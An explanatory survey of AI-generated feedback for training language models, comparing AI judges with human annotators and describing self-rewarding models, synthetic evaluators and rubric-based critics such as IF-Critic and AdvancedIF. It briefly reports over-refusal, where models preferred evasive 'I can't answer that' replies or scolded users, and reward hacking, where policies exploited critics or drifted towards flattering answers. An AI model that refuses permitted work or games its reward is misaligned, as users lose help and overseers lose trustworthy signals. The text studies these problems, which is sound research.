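The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%). GPT-4 with a single prompt reached 68%. Reversing a random quarter of the simulated annotators' verdicts would lower their agreement from 65% to about 57.5%, but it wouldn't change which answer they preferred on average.

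Lee and colleagues report that their AI judge agreed with human annotators up to 78.0% of the time on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. They conclude that the judge does well, since people who labelled the same summary dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. But this comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs of summaries for which the annotator had reported a strong preference. People would probably also have agreed more often on those pairs.

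Bai and colleagues tested their models on 438 comparisons in which the researchers themselves had chosen the better answer. Large models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned before answering. This shows that the models could apply the researchers' standards, but not necessarily that they would have agreed with crowdworkers.

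An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human label as the true value of an answer plus random noise, and contrasts this with a bias that depends on the input:

$$R_{\text{human}}(x) = R^*(x) + \epsilon, \qquad R_{\text{AI}}(x) = R^*(x) + \delta(x)$$

The noise $\epsilon$ averages to zero, so collecting more labels reduces its effect. The bias $\delta(x)$ stays the same however many labels the judge produces, and training a policy to maximise the reward also pushes it towards responses the judge overrates, such as flattering ones.

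Human annotators have biases, as AI judges do. In AlpacaFarm, both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. But Dubois and colleagues found that a single AI judge was more consistent than people. A crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. If that prompt leads to a mistake, repeating it will usually produce the same mistake, whereas a second human annotator has a better chance of noticing it.

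### How people judged the resulting models

In Lee and colleagues' study, policies trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. When people compared the two directly, they chose the AI-trained policy's output 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The table shows how often people preferred each policy to a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made the answers longer, and length alone can make people prefer an answer, so the last column estimates the result for answers of equal length.

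| Task and source of the labels | Preferred to the fine-tuned model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, scored directly by PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful replies, human labels | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies, PaLM 2 L | 63% | 61% |

People rated each reply separately for harmlessness. They judged 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the fine-tuned model.

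PaLM 2 XS worked surprisingly well, given that it matched human labels only 62.7% of the time and chose the same position in both orders for more than half of all pairs. This may be because position bias behaves like random noise once the two orders are averaged. It weakens the labels without consistently favouring any kind of answer, so the reward model can still learn the judge's overall preferences. The reward model's accuracy supports this explanation: after training on PaLM 2 XS's labels, it predicted human preferences 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels themselves did, even though its test set wasn't limited to strong preferences.

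But another of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that small differences in agreement matter. They trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, using a different prompt for each. The first policy's labels matched human preferences 76.1% of the time and the second's 78.0%. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they compared only two policies. Together with the results for PaLM 2 XS, the comparison suggests that an agreement rate is a poor guide to how useful a judge will be in training.

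In AlpacaFarm, training on human labels worked better than training on AI labels. Crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The fine-tuned model won 44% of the time, and PPO raised this to 55% with human labels and 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. The policy trained on labels from the full simulation, including the reversed verdicts, won 43%, no better than before PPO. With 805 test instructions, the gap between 55% and 50% is only about two standard errors. Dubois and colleagues recruited the crowdworkers who judged the policies in the same way as those who labelled the training data, so the policy trained on human labels may have had an advantage from learning this group's tastes.

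The full simulation was more useful for comparing training methods, which was its purpose. It ranked the methods and models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. It also reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human labels, whereas the single GPT-4 prompt did not.

In Constitutional AI, crowdworkers judged policies trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than those trained on human ones, with little loss of helpfulness. However, the human and AI labels followed different instructions. Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, when it asked people only about harm, and they had often preferred evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new evaluation, it told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection if two answers were equally harmless. Training on human labels collected under these new instructions might have produced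 an equally good policy.

Developers can change an AI judge's written principles without collecting new human labels. When trained for too long, Anthropic's model scolded users or told them in stock phrases that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, they would have had to change the guidelines and pay people to compare the answers again.

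### Policies that judge their own answers

In the studies above, the judge's parameters stayed fixed while the policy changed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a single model as both judge and policy, so that training could improve its judgement as well as its answers.

They started with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. The first set contained 3,200 highly rated demonstrations. The second taught the model to judge answers by scoring them out of five and justifying the scores. Open Assistant had no such justifications, so the team had a fine-tuned model write them and kept the 1,630 examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the volunteers had.

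The volunteers' rankings played no part in training after this stage. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each of them three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs, and the second used 6,942 pairs that the improved model had written and scored. GPT-4 compared answers to test prompts from before and after each round. For the first round, it preferred the newer answer on 55.5% of prompts and the older one on 11.7%. For the second, the figures were 47.7% and 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second.

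Any preference that the volunteers didn't share could grow from round to round, because the model learns to write whatever it scores highly and then scores the results. The scoring instructions allow this because they give one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for being true. The answer that says fish make the sea salty could get four points, and might get the fifth if the model judged the claim to be correct.

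Other models partly limited the drift. A fixed version of Llama 2, already trained for conversation, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions of the policy to decide when each round should stop. The team also tested the model's judgement on 541 more examples with volunteers' rankings, and reports that it improved with training. The test doesn't show how well the model judged its own answers, because people had written the ones in those examples.

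Training brought no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead. It describes another variation in which the model evaluates its own judgements. This could make the judge more careful, but it adds no new information about what people prefer.

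Written criteria are another way to constrain a model's judgement, though a model instructed to check for accuracy still needs the knowledge to do so. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, used explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation to create synthetic data and optimise the policy. The survey points out that a reward based on criteria can still depend on people, as in Baichuan-M2, a medical model whose evaluator uses medical records, conversations and the standards in a rubric to learn what to reward.

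*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends safeguards for training on a model's own criticism: comparing each answer before and after revision, removing poor critiques, using different models as critics, and checking against outside evidence where possible. Using different critics should reduce self-preference, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

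### Making one answer worse on purpose

If a developer creates a pair of answers in which one is known to be worse, no one needs to label it. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used this idea to train a judge at Meta without any human comparisons. They took 20,582 requests that people had sent to chatbots and had a model answer each one. The model then wrote a similar request and answered that. The second answer might be just as well written, but it is a worse response to the original request because it answers a different one.

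For the question about the sea, the altered request might be to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is blue. A good answer to the altered request would be a bad answer to the original, and the judge could learn to detect that mismatch. But this wouldn't train the judge to detect an answer like A, which addresses the right question with a false explanation.

The team sampled up to 15 judgements for each pair and kept one that chose the intended winner, along with its reasons. If all 15 were wrong, it discarded the pair. It then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on the judgements it had kept, used the resulting judge to produce new judgements, and repeated the process, fine-tuning the original Llama model each time.

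| Test | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing critics | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| Its difficult chat questions | 58.9% | 84.2% |
| Its reasoning questions | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Agreement with HelpSteer2's human labels | 65.5% | 71.0% |

On RewardBench, the judge beat a similarly trained one that used about 10,000 human-labelled examples from HelpSteer2 and scored 85.6%. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, slightly better than the judge. But the judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts, hardly changed. There may have been little room for improvement, since agreement was already 79.0% after the first round and GPT-4 scored only 79.1%. Or the altered requests may have taught the judge to catch obvious mismatches, which helps on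 RewardBench, but little about the closer choices people make between two reasonable answers.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) warns that repeated rounds could amplify the first model's biases. The design offers some protection, since the way the team made each pair determines the winner, regardless of the judge's verdict. Biases can still enter through the judge's reasons, because the team filtered the judgements only by their verdicts. This filter also removes the pairs that the judge gets wrong every time, which are the ones that would reveal its blind spots.

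### Strong critics and weak demonstrations

In 2024, developers often fine-tuned open models on demonstrations from GPT-3.5, then used the more capable GPT-4 to compare answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that GPT-4's feedback mainly made up for poor demonstrations. If so, developers could simply have GPT-4 write the demonstrations.

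To test this, they trained several base models on the same prompts in different ways. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers and then using DPO with GPT-4's preferences usually raised the win rate by more than ten points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers without feedback did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

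They explain this with a simplified problem in which a model chooses among 100 actions of different value. The teacher's actions are typically better than 80% of the alternatives, and the student's are better than only 40%. Comparing pairs of the student's own actions teaches it to prefer the better one, but few of its actions are as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher gives a better result. By the same reasoning, feedback could make the student better than the teacher if the student sometimes chose actions better than the teacher's typical ones.

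One weakness of the evidence is that people didn't judge the final models. The same model, either GPT-4 or Claude, was both critic and evaluator. Sharma and colleagues chose this arrangement to favour feedback, since the policy would be learning the evaluator's own preferences, and they were surprised that imitation still did so well. But self-preference could have favoured imitation too. A model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers will tend to write like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may have rated it highly for that reason.

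Lee and colleagues also found that feedback can help when the critic isn't stronger than the policy. In one experiment on helpful replies, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, and people still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time. This doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues' main finding, since Lee and colleagues didn't compare this training with fine-tuning on demonstrations from a better model. But that kind of fine-tuning isn't an option for a developer who already has the best model available.

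Sharma and colleagues don't extend their argument to human feedback, because people may prefer answers more detailed than the ones they would write themselves. A language model can need more compute to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both first. They claim only that replacing people with AI in a process designed for people may not be the best use of the AI.

### Dividing the labels between people and machines

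Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4, including a second reading with the summaries in reverse order, and $0.67 with a commercial annotation service. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would have cost about $5,500 with the judge and $62,000 with people. Using 3,000 to 4,000 human labels to choose the judge's prompt would have added $2,000 to $2,700. AlpacaFarm's human labels cost less, about $300 per thousand, and its simulated labels cost $6 to $12 per thousand. These estimates leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge.

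Human labels are much more expensive than AI labels, so it makes sense to use them where the judge is least reliable. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that basic AI labelling agreed strongly with human preferences in some categories of prompt but had notable deficiencies in others. A developer with a few hundred human labels in each category could measure how often the judge agrees with them and send the categories with low agreement to human annotators.

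A developer could also use position bias to choose which pairs to send to people. PaLM 2 L changed its preferred answer in 18% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. If people labeled only those pairs, the average cost per pair at Lee and colleagues' prices would be $0.06 plus 18% of $0.67, or about $0.18. This would catch cases in which the judge had no firm preference but miss systematic mistakes. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will choose it in either order. People would therefore also need to label a random sample of the pairs on which the judge was consistent.

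Adding AI labels to human ones may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the summary data. People preferred the resulting policy to the fine-tuned model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest it might be better to collect far more AI labels than human ones, or to train on AI labels first and then have people compare the improved policy's answers.

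*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger dataset built with both human annotators and AI judges. It contains 40 million comparisons, of which 26 million are curated. In a two-stage process, people supervise the labelling for quality, and AI judges guided by people label far more pairs than people could label themselves.

The team trained eight reward models on this data, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. When the paper appeared, the largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter model on average. The team also reports that its curated data outperformed every existing collection of comparisons, which suggests that the data accounted for much of the gain. But human labels made up such a small share of the total that a mistake in how people guided the judges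 could affect millions of comparisons.

### Fitting a judge to a particular group of annotators

A company that already has human ratings can use them to adjust an AI judge to rate more like its own annotators. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did this for shopping chatbots in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. Three people had rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, giving 9,615 rated replies for training and 1,941 for testing.

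The researchers trained 32 vectors and left the judge's own parameters unchanged. The vectors go in front of the prompt, and the judge processes them as if they were words. Training adjusts the vectors so that the judge's most likely next token is the annotators' average rating, rounded to a whole number. The company can store a separate set of vectors for each kind of rating and use them all with the same model.

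Without these vectors, small open models often did worse than chance. The researchers measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, as with kappa. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54 with a short prompt, partly because it had the scale backwards. Reversing its ratings would have raised the score to 0.39. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, scored −0.75 because it gave nearly every reply a low rating.

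Giving the models the annotators' full guidelines greatly improved agreement on toxicity, raising Llama 3.1 8B to 0.64, but had mixed effects on bias and personalisation. The trained vectors improved agreement over the short prompt for all four models on all three ratings. Qwen 3.5 0.8B rose from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen agreed with the annotators better than two of OpenAI's hosted models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on every measure. The hosted models had only the short prompt and might have done better with the full guidelines.

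The figures for the trained vectors are slightly inflated because the researchers tried two ways of initialising them and reported whichever did better on the test set. The gains also look larger because the starting points were very low, and much of the improvement may come from learning which way the scale runs and how often annotators use each rating.

The vectors reproduce how these annotators rated replies on average, including any mistakes they shared but not their disagreements. If the company changes its guidelines, it can keep the model and train new vectors, but people will first have to rate replies under the new ones.

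## Checking an answer against each part of an instruction

A choice between two answers doesn't record the annotator's reasons, which is especially a problem when an instruction has several requirements. An annotator who prefers answer B in the salt example may care most about accuracy, or may not have noticed that B has a fourth sentence. A critic trained only on the choice can't determine whether the annotator forgave a fault or missed it.

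### From one preference to several questions

A checklist asks about each requirement separately. For the question about the sea, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation correct? | No | Yes |
| Could a ten-year-old follow it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have three sentences or fewer? | Yes | No |
| Does it avoid the word "mineral"? | Yes | Yes |
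| Does it end with a question? | Yes | No |
| Share of requirements met | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last row is the usual reward. For an answer $y$ and a checklist of $n$ items, it is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

where $j_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 if it doesn't.

The checklist shows where each answer fails, but it gives A the higher reward even though a parent would probably choose B. This happens because it counts every item equally, which is a judgement about what matters. Many checklists would also leave out the first question, because the instruction doesn't include a requirement that the explanation be true. A would then score 1 and B would score 0.5, so developers who use this reward still need a separate accuracy check.

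People seem to agree more about single requirements than about whole answers. For *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI judges, pairs of college students decided whether answers met each constraint in an instruction. Their initial agreement (kappa) was 0.67, compared with roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT's training annotators, who compared whole answers. The two groups judged different material, so judging one requirement at a time may not explain the whole difference.

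AI judges also did better when they checked each constraint separately. Wen and colleagues measured how well judges ranked several answers to the same instruction, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.572 when it checked each constraint and 0.513 when it compared whole answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were 0.395 and 0.288. None of the reward models, which can only judge whole answers, scored above 0.133. The best AI judge was Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 0.609 by checking constraints, while people doing the same task scored 0.755.

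The test somewhat favors the checklist method, because people had corrected the checklists and the reference rankings came from the same constraints. The rankings also include a pair only if the better answer met every constraint the worse one met, plus at least one more. Answers A and B would not qualify, since each meets a requirement the other fails. The results therefore don't show how well a checklist handles trade-offs between requirements.

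### Constraints that a program can check

A short program can check some items without a judge. For an answer about the sea, it can count the sentences, search for "mineral" and check whether the last character is a question mark. It gives the same result every time and takes very little compute. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, contains 541 prompts with constraints of this kind.

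Such programs apply exact rules, but they can check only some requirements. The one that looks for a question mark would accept "The sea is salty?", and no simple program can decide whether a ten-year-old would understand an explanation. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) object that constraints written for programs tend to be repetitive and isolated, whereas people's instructions often combine several conditions. One existing method, RECAST, uses code to check hard constraints and GPT-4o to check soft ones.

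A model and a program can also work on the same constraint. If an instruction says that each title must have eight characters, a program may be unable to tell which lines are titles, so a language model can find them and the program can count the characters, which the model may do badly. Wen and colleagues trained their critic, IF-Critic, on data produced by combining the two.

### How IF-Critic learned to check constraints

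IF-Critic is a 14-billion-parameter model that Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in November 2025. It reads an instruction, an answer and a checklist, then explains and judges every item in one pass. A separate model, the checklist generator, writes the checklist.

The team began with 55,000 instructions from real applications and took two answers to each from a pool of 15 models. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, broke the instructions into checklists, and the team trained the generator to imitate those checklists. People inspected 1,000 of the generator's outputs and found that more than 99% were accurate.

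DeepSeek-R1 then wrote five critiques of each answer, giving a reason before the verdict on each item. The team improved this training data in four steps:

1. Two other models, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked whether each explanation was correct and whether it supported the verdict. The team discarded anything that either model rejected, which came to 11.3% of the data.
2. For length limits, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked out the relevant passages, a Python script measured them, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique using the result.
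3. The most common verdict on each item became the label. The team dropped the item if less than 75% of the verdicts agreed, so with all five critiques still available, it kept a vote of four to one but not three to two.
4. Among the explanations that supported the chosen verdict, the team kept the one whose wording was most similar to the others.

Removing the second step, which uses the scripts, lowered the finished critic's score on TRACE, one of the four test sets, from 0.840 to 0.789, a larger drop than removing any other single step caused.

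The team first trained IF-Critic to imitate the selected critiques through supervised fine-tuning, then used DPO to correct its mistakes. Suppose its critique of answer B was right about four items but miscounted B's sentences as three. The team used this as the rejected critique. To make the preferred one, they copied it and replaced only the passage about length with one from another IF-Critic attempt that had reached the correct verdict. The two critiques then differed only where the first was wrong, so DPO couldn't reward irrelevant differences.

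Choosing whole critiques by how often they agreed with DeepSeek-R1's verdicts worked much less well than using the targeted pairs. On TRACE, IF-Critic scored 0.785 with that method, 0.810 with no preference training, and 0.840 with the targeted pairs.

People wrote none of these critiques. They mainly audited the results, and found 96.03% of the judgements correct in a sample of 353 constraints. The error rate per constraint is low, but each critique covers several constraints. If mistakes were independent, about 18% of critiques covering five constraints would contain at least one. The overall figure also doesn't show how many of the 14 mistakes in the sample were missed failures and how many were false complaints.

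### A critic that never finds a failure

Most answers follow most of their constraints, which makes a lenient critic look better than it is. In EvalCritic, another of the test sets, people judged 1,411 constraints and found that the answers did not follow 406 of them. A critic that marked every constraint as followed would match their judgments on the other 1,005, or 71%.

F1 for the "followed" verdicts would look even better. The critic's precision would be 0.71, because that share of its "followed" verdicts would be right, and its recall would be 1, because it would never overlook a constraint that an answer had followed. Combining the two gives

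$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.71 \times 1}{0.71 + 1} \approx 0.83$$

But the critic would find none of the 406 failures, so its F1 for "not followed" verdicts would be 0. In training, it would give every answer the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing.

Wen and colleagues therefore report both scores, called positive and negative F1. The first two columns below are for EvalCritic, and the last averages both scores over all four test sets. One prompt had the general models judge the constraints together, and another had them judge one at a time. The table uses the prompt that gave each model the higher average.

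| Critic | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Average, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "followed" | 0.83 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.854 | 0.362 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.895 | 0.716 | 0.815 |
| o4-mini | 0.911 | 0.753 | 0.849 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.887 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| IF-Critic | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.866 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's positive F1 is respectable but barely above the score for answering "followed" every time. IF-Critic did better than DeepSeek-R1, whose critiques it was trained on, which suggests that the filtering removed many of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes.

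IF-Critic leads Gemini-3-Pro by an average of only 0.009 across the four sets. On the three sets with human labels, IF-Critic averaged 0.856 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.833, though Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on one of them, CFBench. Two annotators judged each constraint in these sets and brought in a third to settle disagreements. Gemini-3-Pro also scored higher on the fourth set, Multi-IF, where the reference labels came from code. The strongest evidence for IF-Critic comes from EvalCritic and TRACE, but the IF-Critic team drew EvalCritic from its own collection of instructions.

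The team also tested critics on pairs of answers in which only one answer followed every constraint. On EvalCritic, the general reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the fully compliant answer in only 57.1% of pairs, not far above chance, and the reasoning judge RM-R1 in 60.7%. IF-Critic reached 96.4%, but the team had removed every pair whose answers IF-Critic scored equally, so its real advantage is smaller.

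Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on overall preferences, so some of its "mistakes" may be cases where the answer that followed the instruction less closely was better in other ways. Even then, it would be a poor reward model for a developer who wants the policy to follow every constraint.

### Using the share of constraints met as a reward

To test IF-Critic as a source of rewards, Wen and colleagues trained two small policies on 18,500 complex instructions. With GRPO, the policy wrote 32 answers to each instruction, and each answer's reward was the share of checklist items it met. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

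| Critic used in training | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench | SysBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 76.1 | 51.4 | 46 | 35.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 75.3 | 51.9 | 50 | 44.5 |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 78.6 | 52.6 | 54 | 59.3 |
| IF-Critic | 81.9 | 58.8 | 59 | 66.8 |

Multi-IF tests whether a model keeps to checkable constraints over several turns of conversation, and a program scores it. GPT-4o scored the other two tests, whose columns show the percentage of instructions that the policy followed in full. The largest gain, 31 points on SysBench, therefore depends on GPT-4o's judgment. The gains on Multi-IF, about six points on the first turn and seven on the third, don't depend on an AI judge, but they cover a narrower range of constraints.

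Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved similarly, from 73.1 to 83.8 on the first turn of Multi-IF and from 37.3 to 66.4 on SysBench. Each training step took about a third as long with IF-Critic as with QwQ-32B. DPO, which paired the answers with the highest and lowest rewards, also improved both policies, but usually less than GRPO did.

A developer could instead reward only answers that meet every criterion. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared this all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of criteria met. Their test counts an answer as successful only if it meets all its criteria. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 51.4% of the time before training, 53.6% after training on the share-based reward, and 58.1% after training on the all-or-nothing reward.

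They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward stops the policy from meeting only most of the criteria. That reward also has an advantage because the test counts success the same way. The results by category are less clear. For instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, the policy trained on the share of criteria met scored 64.4%, and the one trained on the all-or-nothing reward scored 56.4%. A mixture of the two rewards scored 55.7% overall, between the other two, but that result is uncertain because the scores given for its three categories average only 52.8%.

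The all-or-nothing reward also requires a more accurate critic. If an answer meets all seven criteria and the critic is right about each one 95% of the time, the answer will still get no reward about 30% of the time. And if none of the policy's attempts at a difficult instruction meets every criterion, they all get zero, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Rewarding the share of criteria met would still give the closest attempts a higher reward.

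### Criteria written by the person who wrote the request

A model generated IF-Critic's checklists, but for *AdvancedIF*, He and colleagues had experts write both the prompts and the rubrics. Other people then reviewed each rubric, which could have up to 20 criteria. The 1,645 conversations in AdvancedIF test how well models follow complex single requests, instructions from earlier turns, and system prompts, in which a developer sets rules for the whole conversation.

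The person who wrote the final request also wrote its rubric, and so knew what the request meant, whereas InstructGPT's annotators usually had to guess what a customer wanted. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. They also avoided prompts that tested factual knowledge, so a score is little evidence of whether an answer is true.

In one example, a user wants a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric has seven criteria, including that the list has five to eight hikes, that each trail's name is in a bold, italic and underlined heading, and that the hikes run from shortest to longest. The expert found that one answer met every criterion except the one for headings, which were only bold. That answer would get 0.86 if the reward is the share of criteria met, but 0 if the reward requires meeting all of them.

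People couldn't write rubrics for all the training prompts, so the team fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert rubrics to write the rest. On held-out prompts, its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.790, up from 0.639 before fine-tuning.

A second copy of the model learned to decide whether an answer met each criterion. It first learned to imitate experts' recorded verdicts and reasons, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched theirs. Its F1 against held-out human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, close to the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini. The human feedback also made the critic harder to fool, though the team still had to add two criteria to stop the policy from exploiting it.

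The policy trained with these rubrics improved by 6.7 points on *AdvancedIF* and 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. It gained only 0.1 points on IFEval, where scores were already near the maximum. The first two gains depend on scoring by o3-mini, which often disagreed with the experts about individual criteria.

### What models leave out when they write the rubric

The checklist generator was 99% accurate, but it mostly had to separate requirements that the user had stated. Writing criteria for what the user left unsaid is harder, so models may still need help with this step.

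In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed annotators each instruction without the answers and had them write two to ten yes/no questions covering both stated and unstated requirements. For a walking tour for elderly people, for instance, a rubric should ask about rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither. The same judges then compared 1,147 pairs of answers with no rubric, with rubrics they wrote themselves, and with the annotators' rubrics.

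| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The figures show how often each judge chose the answer that people had preferred. They are low partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. A judge that favors these features can easily score below chance. The difference between the last two columns is more informative because only the rubric changed between them. It is 22 to 28 points for every judge tested, including the strongest.

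Models didn't close the gap by writing more criteria. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two random human-written criteria, but 58.0% with its own full rubric. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they wrote matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, although some may have been reasonable requirements that the annotators hadn't thought of.

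Two examples show how a bad rubric can reverse a verdict. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required the answer to say that covering all cases was unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular programming tools instead, so the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that had assumed 3%.

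Judges still made mistakes with the human rubrics. In one case, an answer had to name a real NFL quarterback and use screenplay format. Neither of the two answers being compared named one, and the judge chose the answer that met four of the five criteria. The annotators had considered the quarterback essential, but the rubric was a list of equal yes/no questions and didn't mark that criterion as more important.

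Later work also finds weaknesses in generated rubrics, especially in medicine. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested them on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, and found that they captured the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria in the human rubrics. Showing the model a few example rubrics helped a little, and choosing examples from similar questions helped more. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026) calls the quality of generated rubrics mediocre and finds few significant differences between the models that write them, even though those models include Claude Opus 5.

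The same October paper also raises doubts about the human reference. Expert rubrics scored physicians' answers above deliberately worsened answers only about 60% of the time, so a model that reproduced those rubrics perfectly would still often score the worse answer higher. Physicians may not have written their answers with these criteria in mind, or the criteria may not capture what makes an answer good.

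### Agreeing on the plan but not on its parts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans, a task with much less definite requirements than a word limit. One language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and 15 criteria from each, and a second model cut the criteria to ten. A frozen copy of the model from before this training then graded plans against those criteria.

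Twenty-five machine learning experts checked the results, three for each of 100 research goals. They rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. The generated rubrics may have done so well because the model that wrote them had access to the whole paper, which showed what the researchers had needed to do.

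GPT-5-Thinking's overall preference matched the expert majority for 75.3% of the goals, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority almost as often (73.9%), but its kappa was only 0.27. Most experts favoured the trained model's plans, so a judge could often agree with them just by favouring those plans too. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the majority half the time, with a kappa of 0.08.

These figures are for whole plans. On individual criteria, the same three judges agreed with the experts only 39% to 59% of the time, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the plan. GPT-5-Thinking was the worst judge of individual criteria, though it was the best judge of whole plans. When experts said a plan had failed a criterion, it agreed at least 95% of the time, but when they said the plan had met one, it agreed less than 30% of the time. A judge that marked every criterion as met would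 have agreed with the experts more often than any of the three.

The experts and the judges applied different standards. The experts usually accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. The judges also had to look for problems such as vague details, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost, and reject the criterion if they found any. A yes/no question doesn't specify how fully a plan must meet a criterion, so two people can understand the plan the same way and still answer differently.

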